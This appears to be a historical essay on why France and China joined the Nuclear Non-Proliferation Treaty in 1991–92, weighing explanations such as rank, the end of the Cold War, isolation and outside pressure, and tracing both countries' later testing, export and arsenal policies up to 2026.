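Cabanel insisted that the treaty did not require an end to nuclear testing. Its preamble recalls the aim of ending all tests, but a preamble only helps to interpret a treaty and, unlike the articles, does not bind members. The aim also came from the 1963 test ban, which France had never joined and whose three sponsors had gone on testing underground.

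Cabanel did see a political connection between nuclear testing and the NPT. At the 1990 Review Conference, Mexico and other non-aligned countries had said they would support extending the treaty in 1995 only if there was a complete test ban. He therefore expected testing to be central to the 1995 conference, and regretted that France had given up a bargaining chip so early.

His other objections concerned France's own weapons. French doctrine had held that tests could end only when deterrence was no longer needed, after general disarmament. France had already cut its tests from eight to six a year, and he would have preferred to keep reducing them gradually. He complained that the decision had bypassed the usual channels, and he doubted that it was compatible with deterrence. He also thought France would find it hard to return to its earlier rate of testing, because South Pacific countries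 had welcomed the suspension. He wanted any complete ban to permit occasional tests to check that the weapons still worked.

In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government presented the testing moratorium as part of the same disarmament policy as the June 1991 plan, the decision to join the NPT and the tighter export controls. The French atomic energy commission (CEA) takes a similar view in its exhibition text *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026), which cites the end of the Cold War, diplomacy and domestic politics as reasons to reconsider the tests, and accession as a further reason.

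People disagreed at the time about whether domestic politics played a part. The Socialist senator Jean-Pierre Bayle told the committee that it had played none, and that France could resume testing if the other nuclear powers did not follow its example. Yost reports that critics accused Mitterrand of courting environmentalist voters, and later of hoping for a Nobel Peace Prize. Mitterrand predicted, according to de Montbrial, that his successors could not resume testing because France would not want to offend the whole world, but his successor resumed it in 1995.

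### 3 August 1992

France acceded on 3 August 1992. The U.S. State Department held a ceremony in Washington and issued a statement warmly welcoming the step. The department noted that France had now affirmed its commitment "in a legally binding manner", which Bérard's pledge had never done. It added that every nuclear-weapon state the treaty recognised was now a member, and predicted that France's example would encourage the few countries still outside. When Mitterrand announced his decision in 1991, the Los Angeles Times had written that it left China isolated among the major nuclear powers, but China went on to join almost five months before France.

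France had given up the freedom to define its own obligations. Under the separate export rule it had also given up new nuclear sales to India, Pakistan and other countries that refused full inspections.

France kept its weapons, its legal right to test them and its choice of which civil sites to offer for inspection. It also kept its conditions for joining disarmament talks, although Article VI now obliged it to negotiate in good faith. The British MP Paul Flynn had asked about this in June 1991. The minister repeated that France would take part once its 1983 conditions were met, and welcomed its decision to join the treaty (Hansard, 1991). Those conditions were still far from being met. By Cabanel's figures, the START treaty of July 1991 would leave the United States with 9,480 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union with 7,610.

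By joining, France ended its isolation in the European Community, removed an obvious objection to its plans for the Security Council and obtained a vote on extending the treaty in 1995. In its bill, the government did not mention the easier access to uranium and plutonium that Perrin, in 1967, had expected signing to bring.

In the month it joined the treaty, France said that it "firmly intends" to work for universal membership and the treaty's indefinite extension, in an announcement quoted by Yost. In April 1968, its foreign ministry had insisted that the treaty would have no implications for France.

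## How China decided to join, 1984–1992

China joined the treaty five months before France, although its policy had to change more. In 1978 its foreign minister still called the NPT a ruse, and China belonged to no international nuclear organisation. Its policy began to change because China wanted to buy nuclear reactors.

### Reactors and promises

Deng Xiaoping, who led China's reforms after Mao's death, planned to quadruple the country's output in twenty years, but factories were already idle for lack of energy. According to Medeiros, officials wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, which Chinese industry could neither design nor build alone. They also needed civilian work for a nuclear industry of 100,000 to 150,000 people, almost all of whom had worked on military projects. American companies had the technology China most wanted, but US law barred them from selling reactors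 until the two governments had a nuclear cooperation agreement.

Talks on an agreement began in the autumn of 1981. Washington halted them the next year because China was exporting nuclear material without inspections and would not promise to stop. In February 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz told American businessmen in Beijing that there would be no agreement until Chinese policy improved. He invited a Chinese team to the United States, and five rounds of talks began that July.

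China then accepted the terms it had refused in 1982. It applied to join the IAEA and became a member on 1 January 1984. It also announced that it would export nuclear goods only for peaceful use, under IAEA inspection, and if the buyer agreed not to pass them on without Chinese consent. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House, "We do not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation." He added that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. Chinese officials privately assured the Americans that their government had permanently dropped Mao's view that some countries ought to have the bomb.

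The United States also urged China to sign the NPT, and China refused. Zhao repeated his pledge to the National People's Congress, the Chinese legislature, while still calling the treaty discriminatory. He was in effect promising that China would act as if it had signed, much as France had promised in 1968. Medeiros thinks signing would have been too open a break with Mao while Deng was consolidating power and pushing through disputed economic reforms.

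The pledge soon came under suspicion. Zhao and President Ronald Reagan initialled the cooperation agreement in April 1984, and within weeks the American press reported that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta, Pakistan's secret uranium enrichment plant. Chinese diplomats called the visit an exchange of information. They later said privately that low-level officials had gone and would not go again. In January 1985 Vice Premier Li Peng gave a firmer assurance that China had no intention, then or in the future, of helping non-nuclear countries get nuclear weapons.

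Washington wanted more specific assurances about Pakistan. In the spring of 1985 the American envoy Richard Kennedy gave Chinese officials a written summary of the promises his government believed they had made. They would not sign it, though Kennedy reported that they had agreed to it orally. Congress approved the cooperation agreement that December on condition that the president certify China's good conduct. Reagan would not do so, and the agreement was not implemented.

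China had therefore made its promises without getting American reactors. Some of the promises had an effect, since new agreements with Brazil and Argentina in 1984 and 1985 required IAEA inspection. But the officials who made the promises did not control nuclear exports. The Ministry of Nuclear Industry, which wanted export earnings, handled relations with the IAEA and approved sales without consulting the Foreign Ministry, whose small disarmament division had existed only since 1982.

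### A debate among officials

Around the end of 1987 Chinese officials began to discuss joining the NPT. Medeiros reconstructed the debate mainly from interviews in Beijing in 2000 and 2001 with people he does not name. They told him some officials had noticed that China opposed the treaty on principle but had already promised to do most of what the treaty required of a nuclear power, so it would give up almost nothing by joining.

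China's oldest objection to the treaty was also weakening. Beijing had always argued that the superpowers should disarm before anyone worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and by 1990 the superpowers had begun to disarm. Medeiros's sources told him that the end of the arms race mattered especially to the Chinese military.

Developing countries were joining too, among them Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia, which made it harder for China to reject the treaty on behalf of the Third World. In 1990 Zou Yunhua, an army colonel and arms control specialist, wrote that most non-nuclear states had joined because they wanted disarmament and help with nuclear energy. She still thought the treaty had defects, but credited it with slowing the countries closest to building a bomb.

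Some Chinese writers worried about the spread of nuclear weapons in East Asia. Chinese leaders had said openly in the early 1970s that they feared a Japanese bomb, and in a 1988 article Yu Zhiyong argued that the treaty would help prevent new nuclear states in the region. Perrin had made much the same argument in Paris two decades earlier.

China's nuclear industry wanted the country to join the treaty for the sake of trade. Medeiros writes that membership was a key condition for bringing the 1985 nuclear agreement with Washington into effect. Reactor sales did not follow quickly. In 1996 and 1997 the United States was still setting conditions, including an end to Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran.

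China meanwhile accepted several smaller obligations. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *In the Nuclear Field* lists China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1988, a convention on protecting nuclear material in 1989 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed in February 1991. Chinese diplomats also attended the NPT Review Conference in August 1990 as observers, as did a French diplomat.

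### After Tiananmen

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed large numbers of people while crushing the pro-democracy protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Western governments and Japan cut back official contacts, and Japan suspended much of its aid. Beijing spent the next two years trying to recover its standing. In the Security Council it abstained on the resolution authorising force against Iraq rather than vetoing it, which Medeiros counts as part of this effort.

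The Cold War was also ending. Washington had overlooked many disagreements with China while both governments opposed the Soviet Union. After 1989 American politicians had much less reason to overlook them, and China's arms exports became one of the things they attacked it for.

### 1991, month by month

The Algerian reactor became public in April, when Congress was about to debate whether to renew China's most-favoured-nation status. This status meant the ordinary tariff terms that the United States gave most trading partners but reviewed every year for China. Senator Joseph Biden said China was "rapidly becoming a rogue elephant among the community of nations" and wanted to tie those terms to its conduct on proliferation.

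China defended the Algerian contract by saying it had signed it before joining the IAEA. This was legally coherent but did not explain why China had left the contract unchanged after promising in 1984 that all its exports would be inspected. But China had not hidden the contract from Washington. Chinese officials gave Kennedy a copy in late 1988, and the State Department later lost track of it.

The American ambassador raised the reactor repeatedly, and a senior State Department official came to Beijing in early May to discuss it. The French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, had also raised it there in April, although France had not yet joined the NPT either. European governments and companies refused to make their nuclear trade with China depend on the outcome. On 2 May, two days after China had defended the sale, Algeria's ambassador in Washington announced that his country would let the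 IAEA inspect the reactor. The affair convinced some Chinese officials that Western governments were using non-proliferation to keep the nuclear market for themselves.

On 3 June Mitterrand announced that France would join the treaty. A Chinese diplomat later told Medeiros that France had not warned China. China was about to become the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, and it could no longer point to a Western country that shared its position.

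Later that month Reginald Bartholomew, the US under secretary of state for international security affairs, visited Beijing. He wanted explanations about Algeria, but above all he wanted China to join the NPT. Chinese officials told him that they were "seriously considering" it, which Medeiros reads as diplomatic language meaning that a decision was close. The two countries also had a separate dispute over missiles, which the NPT does not cover. Chinese companies had been selling missiles and missile technology in the Middle East and South Asia, and in June the United States imposed sanctions on two of them over sales to Pakistan.

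On 10 August Li Peng, by then premier, told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided "in principle" to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported that Li said the aim was the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons but did not explain how signing would achieve this. A Foreign Ministry spokesman added that China would attach no conditions. The White House said it had been seeking this "for a long time".

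### What Japan had to offer

Kaifu was the first Group of Seven head of government to visit China since the killings, so his visit mattered a good deal to Beijing, whatever he offered. Li told him that relations had "returned to normal", and the two men planned high-level visits for 1992, the twentieth anniversary of diplomatic relations.

Japan also provided about 70 per cent of the development assistance China received. On arrival, Kaifu announced only $1.5 million for flood relief, on top of an earlier half million, and $360,000 for equipment at a Beijing art gallery. But the two governments also discussed about $6 billion in assistance for economic and agricultural projects.

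In return, Kaifu wanted China to do more to limit arms sales and nuclear proliferation. His spokesman explained that Japan, having suffered nuclear attack, had a policy of urging countries outside the treaty to join. Neither Medeiros nor the Los Angeles Times reports an explicit bargain of aid for membership, and the hints to Bartholomew suggest that China had nearly made up its mind before Kaifu landed. The visit better explains the timing of the announcement than the decision itself. Giving the news to Bartholomew in June would have looked like a concession to American pressure. Li instead gave it to Kaifu as a courtesy to a guest, at a meeting China badly wanted to succeed.

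### From the announcement to the deposit

In September the British prime minister, John Major, also visited Beijing and discussed the decision with Li, a minister told Parliament (Hansard 1991). That autumn China promised to notify the IAEA of larger transfers of nuclear material to and from non-nuclear states.

China was also helping Iran, a treaty member, with civil nuclear research. In July a Chinese embassy official had written to the *Washington Post* that China had "struck no nuclear deals with Iran". In early November, after American newspapers reported on the cooperation, the Foreign Ministry acknowledged contracts from 1989 and 1991 for a very small reactor and an electromagnetic separator, a machine that can sort the isotopes of an element and, at much larger scale, enrich uranium. The ministry said both were for medicine, research and training, and that it had asked the IAEA to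 apply safeguards before they were shipped. The treaty permits sales on those terms. But inspectors had just discovered that Iraq was using similar technology in its secret programme, and the July denial made the ministry's explanation harder to believe.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved accession on 29 December 1991. China joined on 9 March 1992, when it deposited its accession document in London. Some sources give the date as 11 March, which matches neither that deposit nor the later one in Washington.

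### The statement filed with the accession

The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992) contains the five-point statement that China attached to its accession. China began by declaring that it had always stood for the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons" and had decided to join with this aim and the wishes of non-nuclear countries in mind. It repeated Zhao's pledge not to advocate, encourage or engage in proliferation.

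In the third point, which contains the main argument, China maintained that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was "not an end in itself" but a step towards abolishing them, and would work best only after substantial disarmament. The countries with the largest arsenals should therefore act first, by halting the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and drastically reducing those they had. Once they had made tangible progress, all the nuclear powers could attend an international conference on disarmament.

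China then asked for five further measures:

- The nuclear powers should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and conclude an agreement to that effect.
- They should also promise, in a legal instrument, not to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear countries or nuclear-free zones.
- They should support the creation of nuclear-free zones and respect them.
- States with nuclear weapons abroad should bring them all home.
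- The "major space powers" should end their arms race in outer space and stop developing space weapons.

Most of this came from the proposals China had published in 1963 and 1964 as the alternative to treaties that Washington and Moscow wrote. In 1992 it presented the proposals as ways to improve such a treaty from inside. It dropped the charges of fraud and collusion and no longer argued that breaking the nuclear monopoly would bring abolition closer.

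China's demands mostly required other countries to act. China had already promised no first use. It directed its call to halt testing at the countries with the largest arsenals, so it could keep testing, and did until July 1996. It aimed the measure on weapons abroad chiefly at the United States, which kept nuclear weapons in Europe.

China accepted the whole treaty and stated its disagreements as demands that were not binding. A state that wants to limit its obligations under a treaty can file a reservation, as Czechoslovakia did for two other agreements in the same British list. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office listed China's text as a statement, which fits the Chinese Foreign Ministry's assurance that there would be no conditions.

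The last point repeated Beijing's claim of 1972 that Taipei's signature and ratification were void.

### Pressure, image, interest and learning

Scholars broadly agree on the order of events but disagree about what drove them. Medeiros's general thesis is that American incentives and threats played a large part in changing Chinese policy. Events in the early 1980s support this well, because China refused inspections on its exports in 1982, which ended the talks, and accepted inspections a year later. A case from after the accession also supports it. In the autumn of 1992, with Congress close to making China's tariff status conditional, a Chinese nuclear official announced that China could not supply a research reactor to Iran "for technical reasons", although the treaty did not forbid the sale.

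The thesis explains the accession itself less well. The United States asked China to sign throughout the talks of 1983–85, and China refused even though it badly wanted American reactors. American pressure alone therefore cannot explain why China agreed to the same request in 1991. Medeiros recognises this and attributes the decision mainly to China's wish to escape isolation after Tiananmen.

Others also stress China's reputation. Nanthasakunkan, in *China and Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (2010), concludes that China joined to restore its image as a responsible major power after its nuclear dealings with Iran, Pakistan and Algeria had damaged it. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, write that it was "no coincidence" that China signed during its diplomatic offensive after Tiananmen, though they mention this only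 in passing in a study of later decisions. The best evidence for their point is that China announced its decision during the first visit by a Group of Seven leader since Tiananmen.

Chinese officials were discussing membership eighteen months before Tiananmen, which concern for reputation does not explain. They saw joining as in China's interest because the treaty would place little burden on China, might restrain Japan, and might open the way to American technology. The two explanations fit together if the officials had prepared the case and isolation then gave the leaders a reason to act on it. On Medeiros's evidence, the French announcement only hastened a decision that was coming anyway. That may well be right, but it rests on what Chinese officials recalled nine or ten years later, and they had good reason to deny that their government had followed France.

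Chinese officials may also have come to believe that non-proliferation was good for China. The country had almost no specialists in the subject in 1981, but by 1990 it had people like Zou, who argued that the treaty improved security. Officials seem to have kept their older view as well, because China's 1992 statement still made success against proliferation depend on disarmament by the superpowers. Not everyone who sold nuclear goods had adopted the new belief, either. In 1995 a Chinese company sold 5,000 magnets made for enrichment centrifuges to Pakistan's Kahuta laboratory, and Foreign Ministry officials said privately that they had not known about the sale.

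Sha Zukang, later China's ambassador for disarmament, said in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that China had stayed out because others had negotiated the treaty before China entered the United Nations, and because it had lived for decades under sanctions and nuclear threats. He said it changed its mind because agreements between the superpowers and between the two military blocs showed a clear trend, and because a big country "should at least show our willingness" while keeping some of its own points.

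This agrees with what Medeiros heard about arms control, though Sha may have been one of his unnamed informants. It also needs caution because Sha was speaking nearly twenty-five years later, mainly about another event, and misdated the accession to 1993. He did not mention Tiananmen, Algeria or Japan as reasons, but a retired Chinese diplomat would be unlikely to.

Sha had come to talk about the 1995 conference on extending the treaty. He recalled arriving in New York as acting head of the Chinese delegation and finding that Beijing had decided to support an extension of only twenty-five years. He says he persuaded his colleagues to reverse this, largely by pointing out that most of the countries sponsoring an indefinite extension were developing countries and friends of China. The story is flattering to him, but if it is accurate, the Chinese government was still divided, three years after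 joining, over whether the treaty should be permanent.

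## Which explanation of the two accessions holds up

The usual explanations of why France and China joined are the status the treaty guaranteed them, the end of the Cold War together with German unification, how little joining required of them, the discomfort of being the last holdout, and pressure from other governments. Each of these easily fits one of the two countries, but it is harder to fit both, or to account for what the two governments did afterwards as members. The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation were the main one.

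| Explanation | Timing | France compared with China | Conduct as members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed rank | Any time from 1968 | No difference | Support for a permanent treaty and for keeping the number of nuclear powers at five |
| End of the Cold War and German unification | From about 1990 | Stronger reason for France, because of Germany | Restraint for as long as relations between the great powers stay calm |
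| Low price of joining | Any time, once there is something to gain | Harder for China, which had more exports to change | Compliance where it costs little, resistance where it costs more |
| Being the last one out | Soon after the others join | Stronger for whichever country is left alone | Reluctance to stand alone in later agreements |
| Outside pressure | Soon after demands or threats | Stronger for China | Concessions that follow threats and rewards |

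The explanation that joining required little of France and China holds up best, but it cannot account for the date, because joining would have required just as little of them in 1970. By 1991 staying out had become more damaging to France and China. France wanted a common European foreign policy and a larger role for the Security Council, and its absence from the treaty hindered both. China was trying to recover its standing after Tiananmen, and from June 1991 it was the only recognised nuclear power that had not agreed to join. Both governments had also lost much of their public case for refusing.

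### A rank that was always on offer

France and China could have joined as nuclear-weapon states at any time after the treaty opened in 1968. Because that offer stayed the same, it cannot explain why both governments decided to accept it in the summer of 1991.

Without that offer, though, France and China would almost certainly have stayed out. The best evidence is India, which could join only by giving up its weapons. India refused even though the Cold War had ended, fewer countries remained outside the treaty, and it came under far more pressure than France ever did.

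The pressure was heaviest in 1998. India tested nuclear weapons that May, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, describes how the United States and China began drafting the Security Council's response, Resolution 1172, together. The resolution called on India and Pakistan to stop testing, abandon their nuclear programmes and join the NPT, and recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. China, which thirty years earlier had called the treaty a fraud by two powers guarding their monopoly, was now helping the United States apply the treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states to India and Pakistan.

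Neither India nor Pakistan complied. By late 1998 Washington had opened its own talks with India about proliferation. China objected that this made the Indian programme look legitimate, then grudgingly adopted a similar approach and began a security dialogue with India in 2000.

India is an imperfect comparison because it bordered a nuclear-armed China and had lost a war to it. But France and China also thought they needed the bomb, and unlike India, they could join the treaty without giving it up.

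South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs and joined the treaty in July 1991, between Mitterrand's announcement and Li Peng's, whereas the treaty let France and China keep their weapons. Cabanel (1992), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité*, grouped South Africa with France and China as die-hards whom the new international climate had led to join. He could not have known about this difference, because the South African government did not reveal the bombs until March 1993.

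So having to give up its nuclear weapons does not always keep a country out of the treaty. South Africa's bombs had lost most of their purpose, because the wars on its borders were ending and its government was preparing to give up white minority rule. France and China did not think that about their own bombs. Guaranteed status as a nuclear-weapon state matters to countries that still want their weapons, as these two did.

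A government that joined mainly to secure its rank should have wanted the treaty to be permanent. France supported indefinite extension from the month it joined, and the French text of Mitterrand's plan, in the United Nations' *Plan de maîtrise des armements et de désarmement* (1991), includes the aim of keeping nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the existing five powers. China hesitated, which counts against rank as its main motive. Before the 1995 conference it spoke only of a "smooth" extension, a word that Medeiros thinks Beijing chose to leave itself room to negotiate, and Sha Zukang recalled that Beijing first preferred a further twenty-five years.

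### The end of the Cold War

The dates fit this explanation well. Medeiros judges that the easing of the arms race and the treaty's growing support among developing countries were together necessary, and possibly sufficient, for China to join. The French government also cited the easing of East–West tension as one of its reasons.

The Chinese debate, however, began around the end of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell. For China, the start of superpower disarmament seems to have mattered more than the collapse of the Soviet bloc.

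French and Chinese official statements do not address a difficulty with this account. Both governments complained in 1968 that the superpowers were cooperating too closely, yet by 1990 the superpowers were cooperating more closely than ever. Nor had either government reconsidered the treaty in 1972, when relations improved and Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons.

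The Soviet Union's weakness explains the two accessions better than its good relations with Washington do. By 1991 nobody could seriously claim that the two superpowers were running the world together, which had been the core of the French complaint. China was in a less comfortable position, because it now faced a single superpower that had cut back relations with it after Tiananmen. The end of the arms race did little for China's security in the short run, but it removed the argument that the largest nuclear powers were asking others for restraint while showing none themselves.

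German unification could have mattered only to France. China's nearest equivalent concern was Japan, which did worry some Chinese writers, but Japan had been a member of the treaty since 1976 and its position did not change in 1990. If unification had been France's deciding reason, it would be a coincidence that China made the same decision within ten weeks. At most, unification gave France one more reason to care about the treaty's future.

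### The last one out

*Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (Yuan 2002) counts the French announcement of June 1991 among the events that helped push China into joining, along with the exposure of the Algerian reactor and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. The paper was testimony to an American commission on China's exports and treated accession as a matter of China's image. The part about Iraq is doubtful, because Chinese officials were telling the Americans that June that they were seriously considering membership, when inspectors had only begun to find the programme.

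The dates of actual accession are a harder test, because from March 1992 France was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty. The French government knew it would be, since its accession bill in January had noted China's announcement, directly after stating that France expected every state to help strengthen the non-proliferation regime. Yet France took almost five more months to deposit its own accession document. A government that found the position embarrassing might have hurried. More likely, Mitterrand's announcement had already ended most of the embarrassment, because nobody doubted that France would follow through.

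France had also been the only European Community member outside the treaty for three and a half years. It decided to join when the Community's twelve members began planning a common foreign policy, which made its isolation a practical problem.

Accounts of China's accession tend not to separate its position outside the treaty from its diplomatic isolation after Tiananmen. In a note to the 2001 article, Medeiros gave Tiananmen a "very limited role" that probably accounted for the timing and little more. He pointed out that the debate in Beijing began well before 1989, and that China's decision to attend the 1990 Review Conference showed it had virtually made up its mind to join. In his 2002 study, however, he made Tiananmen the main reason for joining. The 2001 judgement fits the dates better. It also leaves more room for the French announcement to have influenced China, since that came after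 the decision to attend the conference and just before China's own announcement.

In June 1991, the Los Angeles Times listed the other important holdouts as Algeria, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Algeria and South Africa joined. India, Israel and Pakistan, which would each have to disarm to join, have stayed out for another thirty-five years, even as the number of countries outside the treaty has shrunk. Isolation seems to lead a country to join only when joining requires it to give up little.

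### Pressure from other governments

Outside pressure explains very little about France's decision. The United States wanted France to join, but it made no threats and had worked with France on export controls since 1975. If pressure had been the main cause, China should have moved first and France much later, or never. Instead, Mitterrand announced France's decision while the US Congress was debating what to do about China.

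China faced threats, but American pressure had failed to bring it into the treaty in the 1980s. Pressure better explains how China behaved after it joined.

The clearest case is the sale of ring magnets for centrifuges to Pakistan's Kahuta laboratory, which became public early in 1996. Kahuta was closed to inspectors, so the sale appears to have violated Article III. The United States considered sanctions, and in May the Chinese government promised not to help nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Yuan treats the sale as an example of a company escaping weak government control, which matches what Chinese diplomats said privately.

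He also lists five sets of sanctions that the United States imposed on Chinese organisations between 1989 and 2001, all for missile or chemical exports and none for the magnets. In the case of the magnets, the threat, together with the hope of better relations, was apparently enough.

China made more promises when it had something to gain. In 1997 it issued regulations on nuclear exports, joined the Zangger Committee of exporters after years outside it, and agreed to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran. The NPT did not require that last step, since Iran was a treaty member under inspection. In return, the Clinton administration brought its long-delayed 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with China into effect in March 1998. According to Medeiros, American officials quietly raised a planned sale of nuclear-related chemicals to Iran in early 1998, and China investigated and cancelled it.

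Yuan is more cautious about the general record. He calls the effect of sanctions inconclusive because Chinese companies reportedly kept supplying missile parts to Pakistan and Iran, but he accepts that the mix of threats and rewards had some influence. The NPT does not cover missiles, which may be part of the reason.

### What joining cost

If both countries joined because they had to give up little, as the French bill implied, they should have easily accepted later obligations that also required them to give up little, and resisted those that required them to give up something. Several events from 1995 on test this.

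The treaty's members extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995, which confirmed the privileges of France and China and had no disadvantage for either. The United States campaigned openly for the extension. According to Medeiros, China worked for it behind the scenes among the non-aligned countries, where it could present itself as both a nuclear power and a developing country.

To win the treaty's extension in 1995, the nuclear powers accepted principles that called for a complete test ban by the end of 1996 and "utmost restraint" until then. China tested a weapon four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would resume the tests Mitterrand had suspended. The French prime minister had linked that suspension in 1992 to progress on disarmament and non-proliferation, according to the CEA, so many governments saw its end as a step backwards on both.

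Sénat (1995), a report by a French Senate committee, defended the decision to hold a last series of eight tests between September 1995 and May 1996. The committee found the plan compatible with French non-proliferation policy and consistent with its own wishes. This was right as a reading of the treaty's binding articles, since none of them mentions French or Chinese tests, but it is harder to reconcile with the call for restraint that France had accepted a month before Chirac's announcement. After protests around the world, France ended the series early, with its last test on 27 January 1996.

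The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, is the main evidence against the simple explanation that France and China joined the NPT because it required little of them. Medeiros calls it the first agreement under which China would accept real constraints on its military capabilities. China was modernising its missiles and warheads at the time and had tested far less than the United States, the Soviet Union or France. It joined the negotiations reluctantly in 1994 and at first wanted to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions and rule out on-site inspections.

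China gave up both positions, though not all at once. The last dispute was over how an inspection would start. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless members voted to stop them, while China wanted them to need a vote in favour. They agreed to require thirty votes in favour in the treaty's executive council. Central Asian countries had been protesting about China's tests on environmental grounds, and Japan had suspended some of its aid. By 1996 China risked standing almost alone, and in this case its wish not to be the last holdout did lead it to accept a serious constraint.

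Both countries still timed their last nuclear tests to suit themselves. France finished testing in January 1996 and China in July, before the test ban treaty opened for signature in September. France ratified the ban in 1998. It also ratified the protocols to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty, a step Cabanel had ruled out for the time being in 1992 because of France's interests there. China signed the test ban but has not ratified it. The ban has never taken legal effect, partly because India opposed it and will not sign.

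The NPT did not oblige France or China to accept the test ban, but joining it contributed to their decision to do so. Membership brought them into a forum where the non-nuclear states could ask for something in return for their votes, as Mexico and others had begun to do in 1990. The French government had not mentioned this drawback in its bill, though Cabanel had foreseen it.

### The 1983 conditions

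France joined without giving up the conditions Mitterrand set in 1983 for taking part in arms cuts: much smaller superpower arsenals, balanced conventional forces in Europe, and an end to competition in missile and other defences.

In a speech to the General Assembly, France (1987) repeated the terms, which included an end to the chemical threat, and said multilateral talks would be justified only after the superpowers had made very substantial cuts. Until then, France would not let other governments count its forces in negotiations it was not part of. The speaker also quoted Chirac, then prime minister, as saying that France would not accept a quantitative or qualitative freeze on its arsenal.

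Mitterrand's plan of June 1991 kept the conditions, although it also called for existing arsenals to fall to the lowest level compatible with deterrence.

Some of Mitterrand's conditions were later met. The Soviet army withdrew from central Europe, and by the late 1990s France, Russia and the United States had all joined a convention banning chemical weapons. But the two largest nuclear arsenals remained far bigger than the others, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty that had limited missile defences. In January 2025 President Donald Trump announced a much larger missile defence system, the "Golden Dome for America". Mitterrand's condition on missile defence is now further from being met than when he restated it.

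China's position was very similar. Sha (1998), in *A Statement by H.E. Mr. Sha Zukang*, told a meeting of treaty members that the size of the American and Russian stockpiles gave those two countries special responsibilities. He complained that each would still deploy 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads after their planned reductions, and he objected to missile defences. He said China had never shied away from its own responsibility for disarmament, but he offered no cuts in what he called its "very limited nuclear force". Six years after joining, both governments could still say that other countries should make the next cuts.

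### The two arsenals in 2026

France did reduce its forces without negotiating with anyone. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* (2026) puts France's stock at about 290 warheads, half the Cold War peak. France stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1992 and highly enriched uranium in 1996, the year it decided to scrap its land-based missiles. It also cut its missile submarines from six to four and its nuclear air squadrons from three to two, according to Rogel (2025) in *French nuclear deterrence and Europe*. Rogel, a former head of the French navy, considers these cuts in keeping with the letter and spirit of the NPT, but he attributes them to the disappearance of the Soviet threat.

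France's nuclear forces shrank when relations with Moscow improved and are growing again now that relations have worsened. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its stockpile, without saying by how much, and might temporarily station nuclear-armed aircraft in allied countries. France has been a member of the treaty since 1992, but the size of its arsenal has continued to follow changes in its security.

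China never made comparable cuts. It publishes no warhead total, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated its stock at about 600 warheads in January 2025, roughly twice the French figure. In *China and Nuclear Arms Control*, a SIPRI paper, Gill (2010) expected steady modernisation and expansion but thought a large and rapid build-up unlikely, with some reason, since Chinese leaders had always seen nuclear weapons as having limited military use. That build-up has since happened. Gill also reported that some Chinese analysts thought a "limited" force need not be small, because China would need enough warheads to survive a first strike and get through missile defences.

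China's build-up now affects the other nuclear powers' agreements too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key reasons why efforts to extend the treaty failed. China's old argument that the two largest nuclear powers must disarm first is becoming weaker, because the United States now cites China's growing arsenal as a reason not to do so.

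The NPT is in poor condition. Its Review Conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. Members could not agree even after the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. They are still bound by their obligations, and the treaty has had no expiry date since its indefinite extension in 1995. But the failure shows how little the members can now do together about the growth of the recognised arsenals, which the treaty never limited.

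### Help to other countries

Membership did more to restrain what France and China supplied to other countries, although China accounted for most of the change. France had backed out of the Pakistani reprocessing plant by 1978, and its main later concession, the export rule of 1991, was a separate decision from joining the treaty.

Yuan found that by 2001 China's exports of concern were going to fewer countries and were mainly components and technology that also had civilian uses. The magnets were China's most serious known nuclear sale after 1992, and China responded to the complaint about them with a new promise.

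Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway. Pakistan had the means to make a bomb by 1992 and needed less help. American reactors and the threat of sanctions also contributed, and accession by itself convinced few people abroad. In April 1992, a month after China joined, Cabanel still suggested that UN sanctions would probably solve the problems posed by North Korea and China.

China's promise of May 1996 was also narrow. It covered only facilities that inspectors could not enter, so China could still supply an inspected reactor in a country that kept other plants closed. France had defended the same distinction until 1991. China gave it up, on paper, in 2004, when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members of that group, the successor to the London group of the 1970s, had required full-scope safeguards since 1992.

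When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it kept an exception for what it had already agreed to build in Pakistan. It later relied on that exception to supply two more power reactors, though other members objected that the earlier agreement did not cover them. All of these reactors are open to IAEA inspectors, and they are at Chashma, where France had once contracted to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan.

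## Where the United States and China stand on limits to frontier AI

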